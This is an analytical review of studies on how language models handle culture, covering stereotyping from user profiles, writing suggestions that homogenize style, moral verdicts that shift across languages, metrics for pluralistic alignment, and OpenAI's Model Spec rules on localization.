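People often describe a picture by alluding to something their audience also knows. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* using the card game Dixit, where a player gives a clue to a surreal picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players pick the right card. For a picture of a cloaked figure in the snow, one human player's clue was "Let it go", after the song in Disney's *Frozen*. One model's clue was "A woman in a long blue cloak", and another's was "Lost in wintry contemplation".

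Six open models, with 9 to 35 billion parameters, wrote clues for the same cards that people had played in 350 online rounds. About 43% of the human clues required some cultural knowledge, compared with 3.9% of the models' clues. Two language models rated the clues, and their ratings of whether a clue required cultural knowledge agreed with those of five human raters about as well as the humans agreed with one another. With a second prompt to consider how the other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language, the models wrote much more figurative clues but still included almost no cultural references.

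This does not fit the idea of a Western default very well. The human clues were in English and drew on films, songs and sayings familiar in English-speaking countries. If the models described pictures as a typical American would, they should have mentioned *Frozen* now and then. The models probably encoded facts about the film, so this may be another case in which a model has knowledge but does not use it.

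The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. Human players choose a card from their hand, often with a clue already in mind, while the models had to write a clue for whatever card they got. The prompts also didn't describe the other players, and an allusion is a poor clue if none of them recognize it. Kommers and colleagues did not test the largest models, which might do better.

Models mention the culture when a picture shows a cultural object, but in general terms. Jiang and colleagues had five models describe the museum objects, turned each description back into a picture with an image generator, and used GPT-4.1-mini to identify the new picture's culture. Its answer matched the museum's record for 55% to 59% of the new pictures, compared with 52% of the original photographs. The descriptions made some objects look more typical of their culture than they were. The models placed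 objects in broad traditions such as literati painting but got visible details wrong, such as describing yellow as gold.

The increase was statistically clear for only two of the five models, and the describing models had received catalogue information that may have helped them name the culture. The same image generator also made pictures from curators' descriptions of 230 of the objects, and these matched the record 52% of the time, about the same as the photographs of those objects. About a third of the curators' texts pointed to one particular object, compared with 8% to 13% of the models' texts. Curators write from an object's records, so they can include details that no one could get from a photograph.

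## Whether adapting to a user's culture serves the user or stereotypes them

Most studies so far measure whether a model's output changes with the user's culture, but few measure whether the change makes the user better off. Supporters and critics of adaptation both fear homogenization. Supporters think a model that treats everyone alike will pull them all towards one culture's habits, while critics think a model that adapts will pull each user towards the typical member of their group.

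### The case for adapting

*Culturally-attuned AI* points out that one society may reject behaviour that another accepts, yet developers train a model on text from across the internet and release the same "one-size-fits-all" system everywhere. The article proposes that AI agents instead learn values from the people around them, as a child growing up in that culture would. On this view, a model can't be culturally neutral, because even its default way of opening an email comes from some culture. Tao and colleagues add that people now write with these tools, so the values in them may distort what users express and help a few cultures dominate.

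Supporters also argue on practical grounds that advice is worse when it ignores the user's setting. Telling a woman to keep her distance from her in-laws is little use if she shares a kitchen with them. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, therapy supervisors who assessed a GPT model's work as a therapist rated its cultural competence as moderate. They thought it could have explored the client's cultural context further, and one said the session felt out of context. These are professional opinions of the sessions, though, and don't show whether clients got better.

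### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how giving everyone the same writing help affects what they write. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Twenty-four Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions. The rest saw GPT-4o's suggestions of up to ten words in grey after the cursor, and could press tab to accept them.

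The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most writers kept typing instead of accepting these, but the suggestions also affected how people wrote about Indian topics. One Indian who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and eating sweets for at least four days. Another, who accepted suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled much of the piece with "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Similarly, a writer working alone described biryani "in Malabar style", with nutmeg, raita and a chutney of dates, while one who accepted suggestions described its "rich flavors and spices".

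To measure the change, Agarwal and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A simple classifier correctly identified the country for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian".

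This is good evidence that the suggestions made people write more alike, but weaker evidence that they made Indians write like Americans. Essays also became more similar within each country, as expected if everyone accepts phrases from the same source. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other. Indian essays moved towards unaided American ones (d = 0.22) more than American essays moved towards unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). But Indians took 53% of their text from the model and Americans 42%, so the Indian essays would probably have moved further anyway. In the emails, both groups may have converged on the model's stock phrases, such as the hope that a message "finds you well".

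The choice of topics hardly changed with suggestions. No Indian who wrote without suggestions picked sushi, while three of the 36 who had them did. If the suggestions had no effect, there would be a 21% chance that all three were in the suggestion group, which was the larger one.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the Americans benefited more. Yet suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, which is not a significant difference. They base their conclusion on the gain in speed per accepted suggestion, which was lower for Indians because they accepted more suggestions. Indians also edited suggestions in a slightly larger share of tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but the significance test treats 100 resamplings of the same essays as new data. Judging by the spread of the resamplings, the difference is smaller than its standard error.

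The experiment had no group with suggestions adapted to India, so it can't show whether adaptation would have prevented the change. In a pilot, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context. The Diwali essay suggests that getting the topic right is not enough, since the model can name the right festival and still describe it as an outsider would.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) comes closer to making the missing comparison. In an online experiment with Japanese and American participants, AI drafts changed how participants wrote professional emails. The change was largest when the AI's culture did not match the user's, as supporters of adaptation would predict.

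### A cultural match in creative work

In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave psychological scales to two versions of ChatGPT and two of Baidu's ErnieBot, and found that each company's models largely reflected the norms of its own country. They then had people solve creative tasks with a model. Users whose culture matched the model's came up with more useful solutions to local problems. Their solutions were no more novel, and on global problems the match made no difference to usefulness.

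Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to flow, the state of being absorbed in a task. They report the same results from a field study that used reports from pairs of supervisors and subordinates.

This is stronger evidence for adaptation than a survey score because it concerns something users want. But the match was between a person and a company's product. A Chinese model may know more about Chinese shops, laws and apps, which would make its ideas more useful in China regardless of its values. The lack of gain on global tasks fits this explanation.

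The judges' own culture might also matter. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor on Assessing Creativity*, Chinese and Western assessors each found stories from their own culture more appropriate, though both groups found the Chinese stories more original. A solution may therefore seem more useful partly because the judge shares a background with the person who wrote it. This is hardly a flaw for a local task, since the people who will use the solution are local too.

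### What a profile does to the answers

A model can provide all of these benefits without guessing what a user believes. Critics object mainly to that guess, because they say a model that is told where someone comes from will base its answer on the group rather than the individual.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this on 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They had seven models answer 55 questions, five from each of eleven topics, in English under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the person. In the second, it received a profile with details such as age, education, occupation, social class, continent and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation of up to five turns in which a simulated user with that profile asked for career or investment advice.

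They used two main measures. Alignment is the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own across the 55 questions, averaged over all 1,000 people. The homogenization rate starts from a group's centre, which is the median answer to each question among, say, people of the same age group. It is the share of people for whom the model's answers are nearer to that centre than their own answers are. Zhong and colleagues calculated it for six ways of grouping people and averaged the results. These are the figures for four of the models:

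| Model | Alignment: nothing known | Alignment: profile | Alignment: career / investment dialogue | Homogenization: profile | Homogenization: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |

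Profiles improved alignment for five of the seven models. They also produced homogenization rates well above the roughly 50% expected from replacing each person's answers with those of a random member of the same group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by replacing individuals with a group prototype. All seven models' rates fell when a dialogue replaced the profile, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a partial reversal of the stereotyping.

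### Why guessing the average need not be prejudice

Suppose equal numbers of people in a large group answer 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point question, and a model has to guess one member's answer Y. It knows how the group answers but nothing else about the person. If it guesses g and the group's mean is μ, its expected squared error is

E(Y − g)² = Var(Y) + (μ − g)².

The variance here is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5, and no guess can reduce that part. The model can only bring the other part down to zero, by guessing the mean:

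| Guess | Expected squared error | People for whom the guess is nearer the centre than their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The answer of a random member | 10 | 50%, if ties count as half |
| Always 10 | 30 | 0% |

Someone who knows only a few facts about a person should guess near the middle. This is the most accurate guess, but it has the worst possible homogenization rate, while the least sensible guess has the best. GPT-5.1's rate of 80.8% is therefore not in itself evidence of prejudice. Answering like a random member of the group would produce the 50% baseline, but with twice the error of guessing the middle.

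Zhong and colleagues also ran permutation tests, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times, and found that five models were pulled towards people's actual groups more often than towards random ones. A general preference for moderate answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model that was only making sensible guesses would also pass this test.

Another measure from the same study is better evidence of stereotyping. It is the ratio of the differences between groups in the models' answers to the differences between the same groups of people. A model that guessed each group's average correctly would have a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 1.77 for QwQ-32B, 1.46 for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.40 for DeepSeek-V3, so these models exaggerated how much groups differ. A lack of information about individuals does not justify that exaggeration. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenization rates,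 but its ratio was 0.95, so it did not exaggerate group differences.

Assuming that a user is typical of their culture can harm them, even if the assumption is right for most people in that culture. Low average error may be enough when predicting a thousand people's answers, but a person asking for advice needs an answer that suits them. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT was less likely to recommend a therapist when asked in Chinese. Even if that matched average attitudes in China, it would poorly serve someone who would have welcomed the suggestion.

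### What the dialogues changed

GPT-5.1's homogenization rate fell from 80.8% with a profile to 32.4% with a dialogue, the largest drop of any model. But its alignment also fell, to 0.539 after career dialogues and 0.574 after investment ones, both below the 0.584 it scored with no information about the person. Its answers moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the individual.

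Qwen2.5-72B had the highest alignment of any model after both kinds of dialogue, and also the highest homogenization rate, at 71.7%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if distance from the group were a sign of attention to the individual.

Results from shorter conversations raise further doubt about whether GPT-5.1 was adapting to the user. Zhong and colleagues cut the career dialogues short for 200 users. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after all five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more steadily, from 61.6% to 56.8% to 36.6%. If GPT-5.1 were gradually adapting to the user, its rate should have fallen more like DeepSeek-V3's. Measuring alignment at each length would show whether the late drop was related to the user.

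The conditions also differ in content and instructions as well as form. The profiles give only a continent, so a clerk in Serbia appears as a clerk in Europe, while the sample dialogue for the same man names Serbia. The model is instructed to answer from its "general perspective" when it has no information about the user, to act as a chatbot that tailors its responses when it has a profile, and to adopt the user's perspective when it has a dialogue. Because no profile names a country, the study provides little evidence about the effect of a label such as "I am from India".

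Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. For three of four models, answers were significantly further from the group's centre after a conversation than with a profile. This suggests that simulated users alone do not explain the drop, but the comparison again measures distance from the group, not closeness to the person.

In another small test, they gave GPT-5.1 the profile plus a few statements about the user's values, taken from the user's survey answers. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements acted as further clues to the user's group. The model may also have described these users more accurately in ways that were counted as stereotyping, since a statement like "strongly values family" is true of most people in most groups.

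### Patients who don't follow the norm

A better test would use people who depart from their culture's norms in known ways. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test around health advice. It creates ten personas for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and randomly chooses which of the culture's values each persona holds. Each norm depends on one or more values. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and on politeness. A persona with both values follows the norm, a persona with neither avoids it, and a persona with just one is neutral.

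Each persona then revealed its habits, but never named its culture, in 18 conversations with a chatbot. Afterward, the models answered 52 health questions from online forums. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of how an answer should accommodate each norm the persona follows or avoids, and scored the answers against it. A model that applied every norm to everyone from a culture would score well on the norms a persona follows and badly on those it avoids.

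GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, did the reverse:

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Suited norms the persona follows | Suited norms the persona avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The earlier conversations too | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The benchmark calls the last column "stereotype resistance", but GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% before it received any information about the persona. Most of this resistance is therefore generic advice that happens to suit people who don't follow the norm, as Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge. On this test GPT-5.2 mostly made no use of the user's culture, whereas in Zhong and colleagues' study a short profile shifted its predecessor's answers towards the group's. Models may well do both, much as the models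 in CAPRI often identified a user's country without using it to choose a unit.

The low scores in the middle column are harder to interpret. Some of the norms are habits a doctor should know about but often shouldn't encourage, such as stopping prescribed medicine once the symptoms pass, delaying care until an emergency, and eating a lot of sugar while drinking little water. Good medical advice will lose points unless the checklist gives credit for bringing up such a habit instead of going along with it. Other norms concern physical examinations or a preference for a female voice, which a written answer can hardly accommodate. This may be why GPT-5.2 reached only 22.2% even when the prompt stated the norms.

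The scoring is rough too. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-5.2's judgements matched those of two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. This level of agreement is enough to trust the gap between the columns, but not a difference of three or four points between rows.

### Knowing which stereotypes belong to which culture

A developer who wants a model to adapt without stereotyping might have another model check its output. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect the stereotypes recognised in a particular culture. They used 728 statements, each a stereotype somewhere in the world, labelled with the regions where people recognise it. The claim that Mexicans are lazy, for instance, is a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

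GPT-5.2 and three small open models judged whether each statement was a recognised stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China. They said yes far too often. In the American context, with English prompts, they correctly rejected only 13% to 21% of the statements that people there don't recognise. The models seem to have responded to the offensive form of a statement more than to whether people in that country would know it. (This is an understandable mistake, because an insulting generalisation looks like a stereotype wherever one reads it.)

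Prompting in another language often helped. Mistral 7B correctly rejected 21% of the unrecognised statements in the American context when prompted in English, 28% in Dutch and 42% in Chinese. The language view does not predict this pattern, because prompting in Chinese should not add knowledge of American stereotypes. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, makes models more cautious about such statements and less able to judge them. GPT-5.2, however, did worse in Chinese (8%) than in English (13%).

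So an automatic check would flag many harmless adaptations, at least with these models. If a developer responded by making the model adapt less, the check would flag fewer responses, but users would get more generic advice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that take speech as input. The models that stereotyped less by gender also personalised less when asked to. Explicitly stating the speaker's demographic details improved personalisation but increased stereotyping on tasks where those details were irrelevant.

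### What would show adaptation to a person

The minimum requirement is that a model predicts a person better than the group's average does. One can measure this with

skill = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of guessing the group's mean),

where the mean comes from other members of the group. In the example above, guessing the mean has a skill of 0, copying a random member has −1, and always saying 10 has −5. A model can reliably score above 0 only if it has learned something about the individual. Unlike the homogenization rate, this measure doesn't penalise a model for placing a typical person near the centre, or reward it for placing anyone far away.

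Researchers could also swap conversations between people who share a country, age, education and occupation. If a model's answers after one person's conversation fit that person no better than they fit the other, the model has used only their shared group membership. Zhong and colleagues could run a version of this test on their existing data by shuffling the dialogues among users with similar profiles. New experiments should keep the instructions the same in every condition and give the same facts in a profile as in a conversation. They should also use several kinds of cue, because the choice of cue can change the result, as *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports.

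The most informative cases are those where a person's values differ from those of their group. For example, one Chinese user facing an operation may have said that she makes her own medical decisions, and another that she always consults her parents. A model that adapts to the person would suggest a family discussion only to the second. If neither had said how she makes such decisions, the model could ask.

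Better predictions might still not help anyone, so some studies should measure outcomes, as Tan and colleagues did. Researchers could easily extend the writing experiment by giving one new group of Indian writers suggestions adapted to India and another group suggestions based on their own earlier writing. If the Indian suggestions kept the essays distinct from American ones but made them more like each other, supporters and critics of adaptation would both be right. If the personal suggestions avoided both problems, the writer's country would have been the wrong thing to adapt to.

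## Which answers should stay the same across cultures

Cultural variation in a model's answers can be bias or good adaptation, depending on the question. A user may expect a chatbot to know their country's emergency number but be alarmed if its marriage advice changes when they switch languages. It therefore helps to separate four kinds of questions: those about logic and fact, local conventions, taste or manner, and moral or personal dilemmas.

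### Facts, conventions and manners

Almost nobody wants a model to reason worse in one language than in another. When Lu and colleagues' models rejected more valid syllogisms in Chinese, they may have resembled one group of people more closely, but a student asking whether a conclusion followed would have got a wrong answer. A psychologist who wants a simulated participant, mistakes included, can ask for one. Facts should also stay the same across languages. The amount of paracetamol that damages the liver does not depend on the language of the question, though an American may need to be told that paracetamol is acetaminophen.

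Governments are the most likely to want factual answers to vary, since some forbid certain claims about borders, history or religion. This harms users, because someone who gets an answer with those claims left out usually can't tell that anything is missing.

Supporters and critics of adaptation mostly agree that a model should give the right answer for the place when the question involves local conventions, such as emergency numbers or date formats. They may still disagree about how much a model should guess. A question in French could come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, and models often choose the wrong unit of measurement even when the country is known. The model can usually avoid the problem by naming the country in its answer, which adds three words and lets a reader in Dakar see that an emergency number is for France.

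Questions of taste and manner, such as how blunt an email should be, have no right answer apart from what the user and their readers like. Supporters of adaptation want a Japanese user to get a Japanese opening by default, while critics worry about Japanese users who write bluntly and want to keep doing so. Both could probably accept a default that the user can see and easily change. But manner can be hard to separate from substance. If ChatGPT recommends a therapist more gently in Chinese than in English, only the manner differs, but if it leaves the therapist out, the user loses an option.

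### A dilemma contains all of these

Suppose a woman writes that her parents have found a man they would like her to marry. She has met him twice, thinks he is kind, and isn't sure. She asks whether she should agree.

Some parts of a good reply are easy to classify. Whether the law where she lives lets her refuse is a fact, how families there usually handle a refusal is a convention, and how gently to put things is a matter of manner. Few people would object if a model kept the facts accurate everywhere and adapted to local conventions and manner. The dispute is over the advice itself. Supporters of adaptation want it to reflect how people around her live. Some critics want a woman in Lucknow and a woman in Leeds to get the same advice, because they think both are owed the same freedom. Other critics accept different advice as long as the difference comes from what each woman has said about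 her life.

### How moral verdicts change with language

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested whether models' moral judgements change with the language and, if so, whether they follow the morals of its speakers. The 2026 revision covers 13 publicly downloadable models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

Farid and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks, where the task was to judge whether an action was permissible or to choose between two actions. A set of 148 scenarios about breaking rules and a much larger set called ETHICS were originally in English. A third benchmark, originally in Chinese, supplied 6,072 items per language. They used a translation model to translate these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because its dilemmas and human verdicts were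 collected separately in each of the six languages. Farid and colleagues used 194 of its items per language.

On the benchmarks originally written in English, a model's English verdict on a scenario differed from its Spanish verdict 18% of the time, from its Russian one 20% and from its Chinese one 21%. Arabic and Hindi verdicts differed from the English ones more often. Some of these differences would occur without a change of language, since rewording a question can also change the answer, and machine translation adds errors.

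A supporter of adaptation could welcome these reversals if they brought the models closer to each language's speakers. UniMoral is the best test of this because it compares answers in each language with the verdicts of that language's speakers. Farid and colleagues measured the models' accuracy with weighted F1, on which 1 is a perfect score. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

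These figures may reflect weak language skills more than foreign morals. Suppose each of the two actions is the right one half the time. A program that always picked the first action would have an F1 of 0.67 for that action and 0 for the other, so its weighted score would be

½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.33,

which is about what the models scored in Hindi. They may have been favouring one option, or failing to reply in the required format. The dilemmas also came from different people in each language, so some sets may be harder than others.

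The Chinese benchmark is even less informative, because the best language, Russian, scored only 0.51, and random guessing would score about 0.50. Farid and colleagues nevertheless take it as evidence that English has an advantage even where Chinese annotators supplied the answers.

### Whether the changes follow human differences

Farid and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical theories in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the 13 models. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, was the leading theory in five languages, and duty-based ethics led in the sixth, Hindi. The Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on harmony or the group. Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes the verdict but doesn't make the moral reasoning reflect the local culture.

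The prompts explain part of this similarity. ETHICS has separate sections for different moral theories, and some of the prompts name the theory to apply. One of the Hindi prompts tells the model that it is an expert in utilitarian ethics. If the prompts prescribe the same theories in every language, the explanations will contain those theories too.

Farid and colleagues also tested whether the moral values of UniMoral's annotators, recorded in a questionnaire, predicted the models' choices. Concern for others' suffering did not predict them in any of the six languages, though the researchers had expected it to matter everywhere. No value predicted the choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness was negatively associated with them in English and positively in Spanish, which is hard to match to any known difference between English and Spanish speakers.

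With 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could easily have missed modest associations. People's choices may not closely match their questionnaire answers either, as Yao and colleagues found. The result therefore gives no evidence that the models follow local values, and only weak evidence that they don't.

Finally, the researchers traced phrases in the answers of OLMo 2 to its training data, which is public. About 89% of the web sources matching its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and they came mostly from the Chinese-speaking world. Farid and colleagues contrast these local sources with the similar reasoning. But a Chinese phrase can match almost nothing but Chinese text, so local sources were nearly guaranteed. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers overlapped with the training text, and the overlap was similarly low in other languages, so the tracing misses most of what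 shaped the verdicts.

If the pattern is as Farid and colleagues describe it, neither side can defend it. People who want adaptation want Hindi speakers to get advice that fits their lives, and a verdict that changes in some other direction doesn't provide that. People who want the same standards for everyone object to any change. Varied answers could stop the whole world from converging on one opinion, but everyone who asks in Hindi would still get the same odd verdict, so the variation would only replace one large uniform group with six smaller ones.

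### What a survey average can and can't settle

Many of the studies that find a Western default treat closeness to a country's survey answers as success. That standard is right for a model that simulates a survey but doubtful for one that gives advice, because a survey average reflects what people believe, and they could be wrong or thinking of a different case.

A model can take account of public opinion without adopting it. Suppose 70% of adults in the woman's country think parents should have the main say in a marriage. This suggests that a refusal may surprise her relatives, and that she might want an ally in the family before she announces it. It doesn't settle whether she should marry this man, since most of the respondents have never met him and many have never had to make the choice.

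Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to consult people in India, particularly those who have been through arranged marriages, happy or otherwise. Without their opinions, a developer will probably rely on those of its own staff and raters, who know less about Indian families. But that risk doesn't justify having a model recommend whatever the majority favors.

An average also hides disagreement. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose option A, so the overall figure is 50%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures also produces 50% overall, although it is wrong by 60 points about each group. If the groups are parents and their unmarried daughters, a model could match the country's average exactly while attributing the parents' opinions to the daughters.

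Dividing the population into smaller groups helps only up to a point. Splitting a survey of 1,200 people by sex, six age bands and four religions leaves an average of 1,200 / 48 = 25 people in each group. With 25 people, a share near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or ten percentage points. Even with a precise figure for young women of one religion, we would not know which of them a particular young woman resembles.

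The individualist answer is still not neutral. A model that always tells her that it is her life and she should do what makes her happy treats her parents' judgement as outside pressure. She may consider that judgement one of the best reasons to say yes, and she did mention that he seems kind. The unanchored scores in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* leaned towards individualist advice, although the dilemmas themselves may have prompted it.

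A model can respect her right to decide without recommending independence, since she may choose to go along with her parents. It could treat her consent as necessary in every country and language, and otherwise help her weigh the reasons that matter to her, including her family's wishes. This still takes a side, because some families do not think a daughter's consent is required. But it is a narrower commitment than telling everyone to put themselves first, and a developer can state it openly.

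### The user who asks twice

Now suppose the woman is bilingual. She asks in Hindi one evening and in English the next, giving the same details. The Hindi answer recommends trusting her parents, and the English one recommends refusing until she is sure.

Her life hasn't changed overnight, so the difference can't be adaptation to her. A model might infer something about a stranger from the language she writes in, for instance that she probably has Hindi-speaking relatives, but she has the same relatives when she writes in English. Matching a national average doesn't help either, because the model would first have to decide whether she counts as Indian or, if she lives in Leeds, British.

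A more interesting defence is that bilingual people sometimes make different moral choices in their two languages. If she leans towards her parents when she thinks in Hindi, perhaps the model should too. But such advice would only strengthen whichever mood she was in when she asked. A bilingual friend would be more useful if he remembered what she had said the night before.

Some differences between the two answers would be harmless. The Hindi one could be more formal and use the proper words for an elder brother's wife or a maternal uncle. The recommendation and the considerations behind it should be the same in both languages. If each answer leaves out half of the considerations, she would happen to learn more by asking in both languages, but someone who speaks only one would never find out what was missing.

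### Three meanings of pluralism

Researchers who want models to respect disagreement call this aim pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three versions of it, and a model would answer the woman's question quite differently under each.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views that people actually hold or consider defensible. The model would explain why some people in her position say yes, why others refuse, and why others ask for a few more months. To test this, researchers need a set of views that people have supplied or approved. They can then calculate

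coverage = (supported views the model gives) / (all supported views)

validity = (supported views the model gives) / (all views the model gives).

If people support four positions and the model gives three, two of which match, its coverage is 2/4 = 50% and its validity is 2/3 ≈ 67%. Both measures are necessary, because a model could raise its coverage just by listing as many positions as possible.

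Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. The woman might ask how a devout aunt would see the proposal. To judge the answer, researchers need evidence from people who hold that perspective, since a model's answers can change a lot without becoming much more accurate. Suppose 70% of such aunts would say yes. The model says yes 40% of the time by default and 95% of the time when asked to answer as a devout aunt. Its answers have moved by 55 points, but its error has only fallen from 30 points to 25, because it now overstates how often the aunts would say yes instead of understating it.

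Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a population do. Testing for this requires a representative sample and a measure of the distance between two sets of percentages. Wu and Bodhwani use total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model divides 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Even at a distance that looks this small, the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

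Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues for evaluation of this last kind, which records distributions instead of single verdicts and describes a model's values without prescribing them. In one of her comparisons, on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, PaLM, an early Google model, gave answers closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. A developer would want to know this, but it doesn't follow that the developer should keep the answers as they are for Russians or change them for the Dutch.

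Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys but produces strange advice. If 70% of a population favour the marriage, a model that matched that population would tell the same woman yes about 70% of the time and no the rest. Steerable pluralism is useful to her if she has asked for a perspective, but it is presumptuous for the model to choose one for her based on the language she writes in. Overton pluralism seems the best of the three when someone brings a dilemma without naming a perspective. It would also give the bilingual user much the same answer both times.

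A balanced list of positions can be a way of avoiding the question. Someone who asks for advice may want a recommendation, and if the conversation shows that a woman is frightened of the man she might marry, a model should not present marrying him as one view among several. The range of positions also depends on whom the researchers asked, since panels in Delhi and London might not consider the same ones defensible.

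Researchers have studied this version least. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 stated both a kind of pluralism and whose opinions defined success. Seven of these studied steerable pluralism by country or region, and ten studied distributional pluralism that way. Four studied Overton pluralism, all for a population as a whole, and none checked which views people in a particular country would accept as reasonable.

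### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority. The weakest are guidelines, which a model may set aside because of contextual cues or what it knows about the user. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization must never override anything stronger than a guideline, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, so a bank's or a ministry's chatbot could vary more.

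OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies this to national versions of ChatGPT, such as a pilot for students in Estonia. Localization may change language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Where a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises that each response will state what type of information is missing and why. That would address the worst problem with varying facts, that users can't see the variation.

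In the same statement, OpenAI also calls for AI that reflects local "cultural norms and values", but doesn't explain how this applies to advice. A recommendation about a marriage involves more than tone, but it isn't a fact, so the promise about facts doesn't cover it.

The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec is more relevant to this problem. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should now follow relevant social norms and use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. The new version also drops most of the detailed style rules so that models can adapt their style to the user. But models should approach questions objectively by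 default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, and the model should not assume one merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

On this reading, a model may take into account that the woman lives with her parents if she has said so, but writing in Hindi would not count as a request for a traditional answer.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the principles containing the rule on localization are unchanged. It also quotes a passage relevant to dilemmas, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made. A prediction based on her nationality would be a particularly poor substitute for her own decision.

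This fits OpenAI's wider reluctance to act as a moral authority. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The reluctance is understandable, but ChatGPT still has to respond to the woman, and its default response will reach many people in her position.

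OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. A marriage proposal that a user half wants to accept would be a better example than most.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's revision has widened the difference. An outsider can test whether ChatGPT follows a rule about facts by asking it the same question in two languages and comparing the answers. But testing whether Claude showed good character in its advice about the marriage would require people to judge the answers, and judges in Lucknow and Leeds might disagree.
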